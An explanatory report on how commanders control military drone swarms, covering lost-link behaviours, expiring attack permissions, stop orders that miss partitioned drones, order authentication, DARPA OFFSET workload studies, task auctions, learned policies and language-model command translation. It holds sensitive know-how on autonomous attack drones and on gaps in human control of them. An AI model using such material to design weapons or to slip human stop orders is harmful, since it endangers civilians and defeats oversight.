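Relay aircraft extend a radio link by passing messages along. In a mesh network, every drone can do this for the others, so a message can take another path if one fails. Russia now uses mesh networks among camera-carrying long-range attack drones to hit precise targets in Kyiv, according to *Very difficult to defeat* (Moroziuk, 2026).

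A chain of relays can break if one drone disappears. *Long-term area coverage and radio relay positioning using swarms of UAVs* (2018) proposes keeping relays close enough that a drone can reach past its immediate neighbour. Suppose a swarm is 30 kilometres from its operator and each radio reaches 10 kilometres. Two relays can connect them, but losing either would cut the link. Spacing the relays 5 kilometres apart requires five instead of two, but the chain then survives the loss of any one relay, though not of two adjacent ones.

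In June 2026, Shield AI, an American company that makes autonomy software, announced a relay test in Oklahoma. A V-BAT, a drone that takes off vertically, relayed messages between a ground station and several Hornet drones built by the European company Destinus. Operators uploaded mission plans before launch and sent changes during the flight, according to Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma*. Shield AI's *Powered by Hivemind* describes a Hornet that received a new target location and worked out a low-level route to it without human editing. The operator still decided whether to engage. Shield AI (2026) reports that in a later phase in Spain, the final attack manoeuvre also required an operator's command.

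Here the software had considerable freedom over routes and formation, while a person decided whether to attack. The relay let that person keep control of the decision beyond the range of a direct link. Neither the company nor Defence Blog reports that anyone jammed the link during the Oklahoma flight, so the test does not show how well the system would work if the link were jammed.

### What a drone does when it hears nothing

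Cables snap and enemies shoot down relays, so every drone also needs a lost-link behaviour, which is what it does when it can no longer reach its operator. The main options differ greatly in how much the software decides.

| Lost-link behaviour | What people decide beforehand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Route and landing place | Ends the mission; needs navigation that jamming may also disrupt |
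| Loiter | Where to wait and for how long | Uses up battery, and a circling drone is easier to shoot down |
| Land | When landing is better than flying on | The enemy may capture the drone |
| Continue the programmed mission | Every route and task | Cannot adapt to changes |
| Attack only targets already chosen | Each target | The target may have moved, or civilians may have arrived |
| Replan towards the objective | Objective, limits and permitted tactics | Harder to predict; the objective may be out of date |

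A drone that loses its link can go through several responses in turn. *DesCert* (2022) describes a drone that flies to a preselected waiting point after receiving nothing from its ground station for three seconds. It circles there and tries to reconnect for five seconds. It resumes the mission if it reconnects and returns to its launch site if it doesn't. After three interruptions, it returns even if the link has been restored, because the software treats the connection as unreliable.

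If GPS fails, a drone of the same design waits five seconds for the signal to return, then uses its motion sensors to fly back to the last waypoint it completed and lands there. A jammer that blocks both radio and GPS could therefore leave a drone unable to follow its normal route home.

Returning is also harder for a swarm than for one drone. If 50 drones lose contact at the same time and all head for the same launch site, they may collide. The fail-operational design described earlier gives each drone its own return altitude, based on its identification number, so the drones can stay apart without communicating.

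In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link in the last few hundred metres of an attack, and many drones now have onboard software that finishes the attack on the target the pilot has locked on to. Michael Carey describes this practice in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), and 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) reports that Ukraine is using more drones that can complete a task after losing their operator. The drone doesn't need authority to choose its own goal, because a person has already picked the target. The risk is fairly small when the drone hits within a few seconds of lock-on, but it grows if the drone flies for half an hour towards a target chosen before launch.

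A swarm can follow different rules for different tasks. Drones that lose contact could keep searching and recording what they find but hold their fire until the link returns. Some targets would escape in the meantime. Whether that is acceptable depends on the mission, and a commander can decide before launch.

### Limits that work without a radio

A commander may want to stop or redirect a swarm that is out of radio contact. The most dependable way to stop it is to give its drones permissions that expire at a set time. Each drone tracks the time on its own clock, so its permissions end even if no stop order can reach it.

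Carey proposes a system based on this idea. Before launch, commanders would divide the battlefield into cells and set how much a drone may do in each cell without human involvement, and for how long. A drone could have full authority to attack a defined class of targets in an empty field but much less authority near a hospital. It would change modes by itself when it crossed a boundary or reached a set time. When a permission expired, the drone would switch to its most restrictive mode until someone loaded a new permission.

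*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that in a recent demonstration with a simpler area limit, a NATO-backed Swedish drone picked its own target and bombed it, relying on a map that a person had drawn.

Area limits depend on the drone's estimate of its own position, which drifts without GPS. If the estimate could be wrong by 300 metres, the drone has to stop at least 300 metres inside the boundary to be sure of staying within it. Carey would bar a drone from operating autonomously in any cell where its position is too uncertain. The map can also go out of date, because civilians may enter a cell that was empty when the commander classified it.

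Suppose each contact with the commander renews the swarm's permission to attack for ten minutes. If the link fails just after a renewal, the swarm could keep attacking for ten minutes after the commander wants it to stop. At 25 metres per second, a drone can fly 15 kilometres in that time. Cutting the permission to one minute reduces the distance to 1.5 kilometres, but it also lets the enemy disarm the swarm by jamming the link for a minute. Shorter permissions therefore suit places where a wrongful attack would be worse than a failed mission.

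### When only part of the swarm gets the order

Drones can pass a stop order to one another, so the commander needs to reach only one of them. Each drone that receives the order repeats it to every drone within range. The order spreads quickly through a connected swarm but can't reach drones that have become separated from it.

Suppose 20 drones are hunting missile launchers in a valley, with permission to attack until 14:30. At 14:00 the commander learns that a friendly patrol has entered the valley and sends a stop order. Eight drones have just flown behind a ridge and lost contact with the rest. The other 12 receive the order and fly home.

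The eight drones behind the ridge have received nothing from the 12. If they follow the rule for silent drones described earlier, they treat the 12 as lost and take over the 12's search areas. By the time they come out from behind the ridge at 14:10, the drones that could have passed on the order have already left. The eight armed drones therefore set out to search the whole valley, including the part where the patrol is.

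Several changes to the rules would help:

- Some of the 12 could stay in the valley with their weapons disabled and keep repeating the stop order until 14:30. The other eight would then hear it at 14:10, when they came back into range.
- Drones could take over a silent drone's search area without taking over its permission to attack there.
- Each drone could confirm that it had stopped. The commander would see 12 confirmations out of 20 and could warn the patrol that the valley might stay dangerous until 14:30.

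A stricter rule would let a drone attack only while it is in contact with a majority of the original swarm, which here means a group of at least 11 drones, including itself. The eight drones behind the ridge would then stop attacking even without receiving the order. But if 12 drones were behind the ridge and eight received the order, the 12 would still have a majority and could keep attacking. Once the enemy had shot down ten drones, the survivors could not attack at all. The expiry time is the only one of these safeguards that works regardless of how the swarm splits, but in this case it comes half an hour after the stop order.

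Redirecting the swarm is harder than stopping it. If the commander orders all 20 drones to another valley but only 12 receive the order, those 12 may arrive with a plan that needs 20. If orders are numbered, every drone can adopt the one with the highest number when the groups meet, but numbering doesn't help the groups act together while they are apart.

Waiting until every drone has confirmed an order doesn't guarantee that they will act together, because confirmations can get lost too. A reply can show that a confirmation arrived, but the reply can also get lost, so it would need its own confirmation. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem and have proved that no exchange of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain that they will act together. Commanders can reduce the risk by giving orders that remain safe if only some of the drones follow them.

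Drones also need to verify that an order is genuine. Otherwise an enemy could send the swarm home with a false stop order, or turn it against the wrong target with a false redirection. A digital signature lets a drone check who issued an order, even after several other drones have passed it on. A number or time stamp in the order lets the drone reject a genuine order that an enemy has recorded and sent again. It is safer for drones to carry only what they need to check signatures, not create them, so that an enemy who captures one can't issue orders to the rest.

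Even with these checks, a drone may receive a damaged or doubtful message. Its designers could let it obey a doubtful order to stop but require full proof that any order to attack is genuine. A false stop order might waste the mission, while a false attack order could kill people the commander never meant to target. But if drones accept stop orders more readily, an enemy can more easily halt the swarm with a fake one.

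## How did one person command more than 100 robots in OFFSET?

One person can command far more robots than the fan-out experiments measured, provided that the link works and most orders go to groups. The main evidence comes from OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), a DARPA programme that began in 2017. Two teams, led by Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman, each built a large swarm and an interface that let one person command it.

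### A mock town full of tags

According to DARPA's *OFFSET*, the programme's planners imagined small infantry units using 250 or more small drones and ground robots in a city. One target mission was to seize key terrain within eight city blocks over four to six hours (DARPA, 2020). The teams worked towards this in a series of field exercises, the last of which took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, an Army base on the Tennessee-Kentucky border.

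The site was a mock town about 300 metres across with some 45 buildings. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, a paper by the Northrop Grumman team (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023), describes the scenario. An enemy was developing a weaponised disease somewhere in the town, and the swarm had to scout the buildings, get past the defences and secure the most important targets. Nearly 2,000 printed tags, similar to simple barcodes, stood in for fighters, civilians, bombs and clues. When a robot's camera read a tag, software looked up what the tag represented. Some tags had a Bluetooth transmitter that could "disable" any robot that came too close.

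The robots were cheap and small. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) reports that the Raytheon-led team had planned to bring 250 but arrived with 183. Of these, 139 were drones and 44 were ground robots. The most expensive model cost about $3,900. The drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes before someone had to change their batteries.

### From a mission plan to five drones around a building

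Before a mission, the Raytheon-led team assembled a plan from a library of tactics and tested it in simulation. The plan specified which tactics to run, where, and in what order, as well as the equipment each tactic needed. Once the team had switched on the robots in the launch area, software assigned the available ones to the roles in the plan.

The commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed the town as a three-dimensional model with the robots moving around it. A typical plan had a phase for scouting, then one for tracking down the main target, then one for securing it. The commander decided when to start each phase and did so by pressing a virtual button, which the team called a signal. Some tactics began on a signal, and others began when an earlier tactic finished. In one run with simulated robots, three signals in about a minute sent groups to the west, east and centre of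 the town.

The commander could also order tactics that were not in the plan. For example, the commander could select a building and the surveillance tactic to have drones inspect it. A program called the dispatcher then picked five drones that had no other task, four with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof. If several drones were suitable, it chose those closest to the building. Each drone climbed to a random height between 25 and 50 metres, planned its own route, and descended beside the building to look for tags. Afterwards it flew back to where it had taken off.

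Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, describe three ways of choosing the robots for a tactic:

- The commander could name each robot by its call sign, which is individual control.
- The commander could use a group label, and every robot with that label would accept the order.
- The commander could leave the choice to the dispatcher.

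Drone batteries run out quickly, so it matters a lot whether a commander orders drones individually or in groups. Suppose each order takes 15 seconds and each drone can fly for 20 minutes. Ordering 100 drones separately would take 25 minutes, so the first drones would land before the last ones received a task. Sending them out in teams of five would take 20 orders, or five minutes. With a mission plan, the commander could launch them all with one signal.

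People wrote the plan, chose the tactics and decided when to start each phase. The dispatcher and the robots' own software worked out which robots would go and how they would get there, but had no authority over goals. One commander said there was no real way to change the structure of the plan during a mission. When the robots found something unexpected, the commander ordered new tactics. OFFSET is therefore good evidence that group-level control lets one person direct a large swarm, but not that software must choose the tasks.

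### How hard the commanders worked

Adams and colleagues measured the workload of two commanders over 12 shifts. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, while other sensors picked up speech and background noise. Every five seconds, a model combined these measurements into a workload score, and a score of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 were in overload, or 3.1%, although the paper gives 3.2%.

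The paper's abstract says that workload crossed the overload threshold "frequently", but the percentage is small because each spell above the threshold was short. The 377 estimates above the threshold cover five seconds each, which adds up to about 31 minutes out of nearly 17 hours. The longest spell lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams says that the overload lasted "just for a few minutes at a time".

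Some periods were much harder than average. On 16 November, with important visitors watching, the team tried to launch all 91 of that day's physical robots at once and keep as many as possible moving. During the first 35 minutes, 16% of the estimates were in overload. Robots blocked one another's paths, and the commander intervened instead of waiting for them to clear the blockages themselves. The mock defences disabled many robots, which then headed back by themselves. The commander had to work out which returning robots had finished their tasks and which had been "hit".

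The number of robots was not the main cause of overload. The longest spell of overload came when a commander was trying to give orders to just 30 simulated robots through a system that kept failing. The shift with the highest share of overload, 9%, involved 26 simulated robots. This fits the view of Hunt and colleagues that no single limit applies to every swarm, because the manageable size depends on the task, the interface and how the swarm behaves.

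### When commanders had to pick robots by hand

After the exercise, one commander reported feeling "red lined" when they had to keep picking robots by hand. This happened in an early shift that mixed real and simulated drones. The dispatcher treated both kinds alike, but the commander had orders to launch only simulated ones, because a real drone taking off unexpectedly could have endangered the safety crew. The commander therefore had to search the launch area for suitable drones one at a time. Both commanders said that choosing individual robots increased their workload, and one said it left them "stuck in the mud" and unable to think at a higher level.

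These remarks support the argument against individual control, since the same people found the same system much harder to use when they could not delegate the choice of robots. However, the team had built the interface mainly for commanding groups, so a better tool for selecting individual robots might have reduced the difference. A setting that limited the dispatcher to simulated drones would also have solved the commander's problem without giving the dispatcher more freedom.

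Entering detailed orders was slow too. To stop a ground robot near a particular tag, a commander had to allow for errors in the robot's position, nearby obstacles and how the route planner behaved. Newer systems may make this easier by accepting orders in ordinary language. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes software that turns one instruction into a mission for several drones, but its developers tested it with only one to five drones and no human participants, so its effect on a commander's workload is unknown.

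Delayed information caused a different problem. At one point, the positions on the commander's display were at least half a minute out of date. "We were flying blind," the commander said. In half a minute, a drone moving at 10 metres per second covers 300 metres, roughly the width of the town. The dispatcher was using the same outdated positions, so it couldn't reliably identify which drones were nearest to a building.

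On 17 November, in gusts of 28 miles per hour, some of the older drones began falling out of the sky soon after launch. Colleagues urged the commander to recall the remaining drones of that model, but the display was not receiving position data, and the commander couldn't order them home until the data returned several minutes later.

### Limits of the workload study

Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project since 2017. Raytheon said operators needed very little training, according to Airforce Technology, but a study of two experts cannot test that. C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reported that the company planned to train active-duty soldiers at a later Army event and ask for their feedback.

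The workload model has several weaknesses. Its developers had trained it for a task that simulated supervising one remotely piloted aircraft, not a swarm. The commander's job depended heavily on watching the display, but the headset left no room for an eye tracker. Adams and colleagues instead used a fixed average for visual workload, so that part of the score would not have risen if a commander had too much to look at. The noise meter malfunctioned during every shift, and some speech data was missing.

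Other errors probably pushed the scores up. Stress makes the heart beat faster, which seems to have raised the model's estimates of physical effort. The commanders also rated their own workload about every ten minutes, and their ratings were generally lower than the model's estimates. The scores are therefore more useful for showing when the work got harder than how close a commander was to being overloaded. The study measured the commanders' workload but did not measure the quality of their decisions.

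The study's total of more than 100 robots includes simulated ones. In the shifts where Adams and colleagues measured a single commander's workload, no more than 93 physical robots took part in a working swarm. The simulated robots could not block one another, so they caused less trouble than real ones. A later shift had 140 physical robots, but two people commanded them. Around 40% of all the workload estimates come from that shift, from runs with only simulated robots, or from runs with about 30 robots.

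Raytheon told C4ISRNET that one operator had controlled 130 physical and 30 simulated drones. These numbers don't match any of the 14 shifts for which Adams and colleagues list robot counts, although the team completed 20 shifts. The claim may well be true, but the study has no workload data for it.

The tags made the mission easier than a real one. Software can identify a printed tag reliably, but when analyzing camera images of a real street it might misidentify a civilian as a fighter or miss a bomb. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that such errors, or having to check live video, could increase the commander's workload. In earlier exercises, the team had found video of little use outdoors because the images were poor and the network could carry little of it. The commander at Fort Campbell therefore worked mostly from icons that the software had placed on the map. The mission was also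 easier because robots "disabled" by the enemy returned on their own and could rejoin it, unlike robots disabled in real combat.

### The people "one operator" leaves out

Northrop Grumman's team reported a larger physical swarm under one operator, with 84 drones and 90 ground robots, or 174 robots in total. The operator drew search areas and routes on a map, and software assigned the robots. In one example, nine tactics and 14 marks on the map were enough to deploy every available robot. In a run with 100 robots, the swarm found about 600 tags in the first 20 minutes.

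The operator had a lot of help. Taranta and colleagues describe five roles, and say that each carried as much responsibility as one person could handle without becoming overloaded.

| Role | Work | People at Fort Campbell |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm commander | Sets objectives and changes the plan, but does not send orders to the swarm | 1 |
| Swarm operator | Turns the plan into tactics and sends them | 1 |
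| Swarm health engineer | Monitors the network and the robots, fixes faults remotely, and can help command individual robots | 1 |
| Field operations officer | Manages launch, recovery, repairs and safety | 1 |
| Field support | Sets out, recovers and maintains the robots | 8–9 |

An engineer from the company that supplied the radios also helped, bringing the total to 13 or 14 people, or about 13 robots per person instead of 174. Counting only the commander, operator and health engineer gives 58 robots per person. The figure of 13 is low partly because the team was testing experimental robots with short-lived batteries, and Taranta and colleagues expect the need for field support to fall as the technology improves. But without the commander and health engineer, a lone operator would also have had to decide what the swarm should achieve and deal with individual robots that went wrong.

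The Raytheon-led team's commanders also had help with decisions. A colleague told them which parts of the plan to start and which tactics to issue, while others watched for safety problems and changed batteries. But both commanders said that talking to colleagues added to their workload.

Splitting the command also had mixed effects. When two people shared the swarm of 140 physical robots, one took the west side of their area and the other took the east. The first said this reduced the workload. The second felt it increased it, because the two had to warn each other about possible conflicts and work out whose orders had caused something near the boundary. Adams and colleagues recorded physiological data only for the first commander, whose workload never reached overload.

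Northrop Grumman's 174 robots spent most of their time scouting, the easiest phase of the mission. Their positioning and sensor errors were too large for ground robots to enter buildings reliably, so the team rarely attempted the later assault phases. Taranta and colleagues say that better robots would have needed more tactics, especially for coordinating assaults and securing buildings. Hardware faults and gaps in the automation sometimes stopped the operator from giving new group orders, leaving robots idle. The exercise therefore shows that one operator can send 174 robots to search a town, but not that the same person could direct them through a battle.

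### Large numbers or lost links, but not both

Adams and colleagues assumed that the commander would be near the battle with reliable, fast data links, and OFFSET was not designed to test what happens when a swarm loses its commander. The robots in their swarm communicated through a local LTE network, the technology used for 4G mobile phones, and each needed a clear line of sight to the base station. Robots often lost contact behind buildings and could not communicate at all inside them.

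The network failed repeatedly on 17 and 18 November. Each time the team restarted it, they also had to restart the dispatcher and every robot, which shows how much this system depended on a central network. The failures are weak evidence of how a swarm would cope with jamming mid-mission, because they were accidental and many of the robots were still in the launch area.

Northrop Grumman's robots used a mesh network, so they did not need a base station, but the software that assigned tasks ran centrally. If it failed or lost contact with the robots, the operator could not command the swarm. At an earlier exercise, the team had tried replacement software that let robots out of direct contact with the operator take on tasks through other robots.

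The CODE trials that DARPA ran at Yuma tested the opposite conditions.

| | OFFSET at Fort Campbell | CODE at Yuma |
|---|---|---|
| Most real robots in one team | 174 | 6 |
| Link to the commander | Meant to work throughout, with accidental failures | Deliberately cut |
| GPS | Available, with errors of up to 5 metres | Deliberately cut |
| Response to surprises | A person could order new tactics | The aircraft replanned by themselves |

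The two results together don't show that 100 drones could carry on without a commander, partly because communication gets harder as a swarm grows. Taranta and colleagues found that their original messaging software did not work well with more than a few tens of robots on the mesh network. So many radios were transmitting at once that messages got lost, and attempts to resend them made the network almost unusable. The team had to write its own system to reach larger numbers. Aircraft that share information well in a group of six might therefore fail to do so in a group of 100.

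Physical crowding also grows with the number of robots. At Fort Campbell, GPS errors forced the Raytheon-led team to park its robots five metres apart, and drones that couldn't find a clear path had to hover, using up their batteries. Robots tried to resolve these blockages themselves, but when one lasted too long, the commander could order the robot to move a set distance and try again, as long as there was a communications link.

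Software could take over some of this work without authority over goals. It could move a blocked drone to a different height, for example, without changing the drone's mission. The decision about what to do after the scouting phase, however, depends on what the robots have found. Planners could write rules for the discoveries they expect, but OFFSET left that decision to a person with a working link. To test both limits together, a team would have to launch 100 or more real robots, cut the commander's link partway through, and record which problems the swarm could no longer solve.

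## How does an order to a swarm become actions by each drone?

OFFSET's dispatcher assigned the nearest suitable robots to each tactic. That rule works when one program has every robot's location and suitable robots are interchangeable. Other swarm controllers use auctions, local movement rules, hierarchies or policies learned in simulation. With all of these methods, the commander doesn't have to choose individual drones, but somebody still has to define what counts as a good result.

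### Auctions

In an auction, each drone calculates a score for how well it could do each task, using a formula that people wrote beforehand. The score is the drone's bid, and the drone with the highest bid gets the task.

Suppose drones A and B have to survey two sites after a storm, and each has enough battery for only one. Site X has priority 10 and site Y has priority 6. A drone's score for a site is the site's priority minus the drone's distance from it in kilometres.

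| | Site X (priority 10) | Site Y (priority 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 10 − 2 = 8 | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| Drone B | 10 − 5 = 5 | 6 − 5 = 1 |

The highest bid is A's 8 for X, so A goes to X. B is left with Y, where it scores 1, so the total is 9. Sending A to Y and B to X would have scored 5 + 5 = 10. The auction misses this plan because it accepts the highest single bid regardless of what that leaves for the other drone.

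Now suppose the commander raises Y's priority to 10. A's score for Y rises to 9 and B's rises to 5. A's 9 is now the highest bid, so A goes to Y and B goes to X. By changing one priority, the commander has redirected both drones without assigning either a task, and might not even know which drones are flying.

Small changes in priority may not change what the drones do. If the commander had raised Y's priority only to 8, A would still have bid more for X, and neither drone would have changed course. The drones switch once Y's priority passes 9.

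Engineers also affect the scores. Suppose Y's priority is still 6, but an engineer has set the software to subtract two points per kilometre instead of one. A still goes to X, with a score of 6, but B's score for Y is now −4. If the software ignores tasks with negative scores, no drone surveys Y, even though the commander asked for both sites.

### Running an auction without an auctioneer

An auction doesn't need a central planner. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, showed how vehicles can run one among themselves. In their consensus-based bundle algorithm, each drone holds a list of tasks, called a bundle, and repeats four steps:

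1. The drone adds tasks to its bundle one at a time. It considers only tasks for which it can beat the highest bid it knows of, and picks the one that adds most to its total score.
2. It tells its neighbours the highest bid it knows of for each task, and which drone made that bid.
3. It compares its neighbours' lists with its own. If another drone has bid more for one of its tasks, it drops that task and every task it added afterwards, because it worked out those later scores on the assumption that it would also do the earlier task.
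4. It looks for new tasks to fill the gap, and the cycle repeats until the bids stop changing.

In the survey example with the original priorities, both drones first bid for X. B then receives A's bid of 8, drops X and bids 1 for Y. In a large swarm, a bid may take several rounds to reach every drone.

Choi and colleagues proved that the process ends with no two drones holding the same task, and that the total score is at least half of the best possible total. The case where each drone takes one task and no score is negative shows why. Accepting a bid removes one drone and one task from the auction, so it rules out at most two pairings in the best plan, the one that used that drone and the one that used that task. Neither pairing could have scored more than the accepted bid, which was the highest available, so the best plan is worth at most twice as much as the auction's result. In the survey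 example, the auction scored 9 points out of a possible 10.

The drones can settle on separate tasks even if they disagree about the facts, although a plan based on wrong distances may be poor. They must exchange messages to do this, so groups that lose contact may duplicate each other's work.

The proofs also assume that a task never becomes more valuable because the drone already has others. Real tasks can break this assumption, since a photo of one side of a damaged bridge may be much more useful with a photo of the other side. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) describes a version for satellites that scores each bundle by how much of the mission it covers. These scores don't always satisfy the assumption, so the software adjusts the bids to make sure the satellites can still agree.

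The algorithm is still a standard point of comparison for newer methods. In *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), robots bid for groups of nearby tasks instead of single ones, so they don't have to criss-cross the area. *Varying Bundle Size Reactive Multi-Task Assignment using Selective Cost Estimation* (2026) keeps a central planner but has each robot estimate its own costs. The planner can then compare whole plans and would find the 10-point one in the survey example. Finding the best plan gets much harder when each robot can take several tasks, because no known method reliably does it quickly once there are many tasks.

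### Local movement rules

Some swarms have no allocation step, and each drone simply reacts to its neighbours. A well-known model of this kind comes from biology. Couzin, Krause and colleagues (2002), in *Collective Memory and Spatial Sorting in Animal Groups*, simulated fish schools and bird flocks by giving each animal three zones, one around another:

- In the innermost zone, the zone of repulsion, the animal turns away from any neighbour. This rule overrides the other two.
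- In the zone of orientation, it turns to match its neighbours' direction.
- In the zone of attraction, it turns towards its neighbours.

An animal with neighbours in both outer zones averages the two directions. The simulation repeats the calculation for each animal every tenth of a second, adding a small random error and limiting how fast the animal can turn.

Groups of 10 to 100 simulated animals formed four patterns. Some groups milled about with no common direction, and some circled an empty centre. Others travelled together while members changed places, or flew closely aligned in a nearly straight line. No animal had a plan for these patterns. The widths of the zones largely determined which pattern formed. An engineer could therefore turn a milling group into a travelling one by widening the zone of orientation, although group behaviour can change abruptly.

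These rules keep a group together but don't give it a task. To send the group to site X, someone has to add a rule that pulls drones towards X, or steer some of the drones there. Goodrich, Sujit and colleagues (2011), in *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams*, compared ways of steering simulated groups through a few of their members. A person could influence a group more effectively through leaders, which the others follow, than through predators, which the others flee. In some types of group, "stakeholders" kept their influence better than leaders did. A stakeholder responds to its neighbours as well as to the operator, which presumably makes it less likely to leave the group behind.

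### Hierarchies

A hierarchy lets a few capable robots guide many simple ones. Varadharajan, Soma and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchies define the scalability of robot swarms*, simulated a radiation clean-up in which at least ten cheap, radiation-resistant workers had to gather at each contaminated site. In one version, the workers explored by themselves and signalled nearby workers when they found a site. In another, guides with long-range sensors explored first, made a map, returned to base and led the workers out in a chain.

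In the largest environment, the swarm of equals needed 64 workers to succeed every time, while the hierarchy needed ten workers and two guides. The paper's cost figures imply that a guide costs as much as three workers, so the hierarchy cost about a quarter as much as the swarm of equals. In a third version, guides and workers explored together. They found the sites quickly, but many workers got stuck and never reached them. Tests with real robots, in which guides led four or six workers, gave results similar to the simulations.

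A commander of such a swarm could send an order to the guides alone, and the workers would not need to know the objective. In the experiment, the guides found the sites and directed workers to them, but people had already decided what the robots should look for and how many workers each site needed.

### Learned policies

A policy is a rule that turns what a drone observes into its next action. Engineers can write the policy themselves or have software develop it through trial and error in simulation, a method called multi-agent reinforcement learning. The simulation gives the drones a reward, a number that is higher for better results, and the training software adjusts the policy to increase the reward.

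Training can use information that the drones won't have in flight. *Communication-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Cooperative UAV Deployment* (2026) trains drones to position themselves as radio relays. During training, a program called a critic uses information about the whole swarm to estimate how well the drones are doing. The critic isn't used in flight, when each drone acts on its own observations and messages from its neighbours.

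Other learned swarms still share information widely. *A Cross-Layered Multi-Drone Coordination for Medical Supply Delivery during Disaster Response Management* (2026) describes medical delivery drones that rely on shared data about the mission and use one shared neural network. The network gives each drone a value for each of six possible actions, and the drone uses those values to choose its own action.

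In reinforcement learning, the reward serves the same purpose as priorities in an auction. For drones that relay messages under jamming, *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Collaborative UAV Relay Networks* (2025) combines several objectives for the whole system into one weighted score. The weights change during training so that the drones first learn to operate safely and then to perform well. Each drone also gets a reward for its own actions.

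Individual and shared rewards can teach different behaviour. In the survey example with the original priorities, drone A would learn to go to X if it were rewarded only for its own score, because it would get 8 points instead of 5. If both drones received the total as their reward, A would learn to go to Y, because the total would be 10 instead of 9. But a shared reward makes it harder to work out which drone's action improved the result. *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) found that drones trained with individual rewards learned faster and needed fewer steps to finish their tasks.

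Learning moves some decisions from the commander to the engineers. In an auction, the commander can change a priority mid-mission and the next round of bids will reflect it. If engineers trained a policy with Y always worth 6 points, the commander can't raise Y to 10 in flight. That would work only if the engineers had made the priority an input to the policy and trained the drones on many different values.

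### Four ways to influence a swarm

*Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) sorts the prepared tactics and less direct methods described earlier into four ways of influencing a swarm.

| Method | What the person does | In the survey example |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a behaviour | Picks from a library of prepared behaviours | Orders the group to survey, then to return |
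| Setting parameters | Changes a number in the swarm's rules | Raises Y's priority from 6 to 10 |
| Changing the environment | Places markers, usually virtual, that drones respond to | Puts a virtual beacon at Y that attracts nearby drones |
| Steering leaders | Controls a few drones that influence the rest | Flies one drone to Y and lets others follow |

Selecting behaviours seems to be the easiest method for beginners. In one experiment that Kolling and colleagues review, untrained operators did better at a foraging task when they selected behaviours directly than when they placed beacons that triggered the same behaviours. Selecting behaviours needs little bandwidth, but the robots have to work reliably between commands, and the operator has to recognise which behaviour suits the situation.

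Operators can control very large groups by changing the environment. In one simulation, they controlled up to 50,000 robots with virtual pheromones, digital versions of ants' scent trails. Steering leaders takes more of an operator's attention but allows finer control. In a small study, swarms with a human-steered leader found radiation sources significantly better than a fully autonomous swarm.

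Kolling and colleagues found little evidence about how well people can control a swarm by setting parameters. One simulated system let an operator mark areas as likely or unlikely to contain targets and set each drone's "conformity", which determined whether the drone acted on those markings. Nobody had tested that system with users.

A more recent interface lets a person direct a swarm by drawing areas that attract or repel it. Each drone steers so that the time the group spends in each place matches the drawing. *A Game Benchmark for Real-Time Human-Swarm Control* (Meyer, Pinosky and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which two players use this interface to try to capture each other's simulated drones. The same drawings worked for 6, 12 and 24 drones. Captured drones change sides, so team sizes keep changing, but a player's last drawing still applies to however many drones remain.

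### Where the software has discretion

A swarm controller that only matches drones to tasks has limited influence over the mission. In the survey example, a bad match loses one point out of ten. Four other decisions can matter much more, and each may belong to the commander, to engineers before the mission, or to the software during it.

Someone has to split the objective into tasks. If the order is to find out whether people can safely return to a town, whoever lists the sites to inspect decides whether a drone checks the dam upstream.

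Someone also has to score the tasks, which includes setting priorities and deciding how much distance, battery use or risk should count against a task. The commander may see only the priorities, while the other numbers stay in the software.

The software can treat a limit as absolute or as a penalty to weigh against the objective. Suppose A's route to X crosses an area the commander wants drones to avoid. If the software treats the area as closed, A has to find another route. If it instead deducts two points for crossing the area, A's bid for X falls from 8 to 6, which is still the highest bid, so A flies through the area.

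The last decision is what counts as finishing the work. A drone could count Y as surveyed when it arrives, when it has taken a set number of photos, or when a person has confirmed that the photos are clear. In the radiation simulation, a mission succeeded when the robots had found every site and ten workers had gathered at each one, whether or not they had removed any radiation. A less strict definition frees drones for other work sooner but may leave the job unfinished.

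If people make all four decisions, the software can assign every drone without having any goal-level authority.

### Orders in ordinary language

Language models can do much of the work of turning a commander's order into actions by each drone. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) gives the example of two drones searching a building while a third relays their signals. Without a language model, the operator has to find the building's coordinates, plan a route for each drone, set up the sensors, position the relay drone, and then watch the mission and step in when necessary.

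Developers give language models very different amounts of freedom. *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) describes a system that translates spoken or written commands, filters out unsafe ones and passes the rest to a language model. The model writes a behaviour tree, a branching set of instructions that tells the robots what to do and what to try if a step fails. An ordinary program then rejects any tree with an action not on an approved list. This check keeps invented actions from reaching the robots, but it doesn't establish whether the model chose the right action. A valid instruction to survey X would pass even if the commander meant Y.

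*Auto-HSI* (2026) gives the model more freedom by letting it write the code that runs on each robot, so users can ask for behaviours that nobody has prepared, such as moving in a particular shape in response to a gesture of their choice. But nobody can rehearse these behaviours before a user asks for them.

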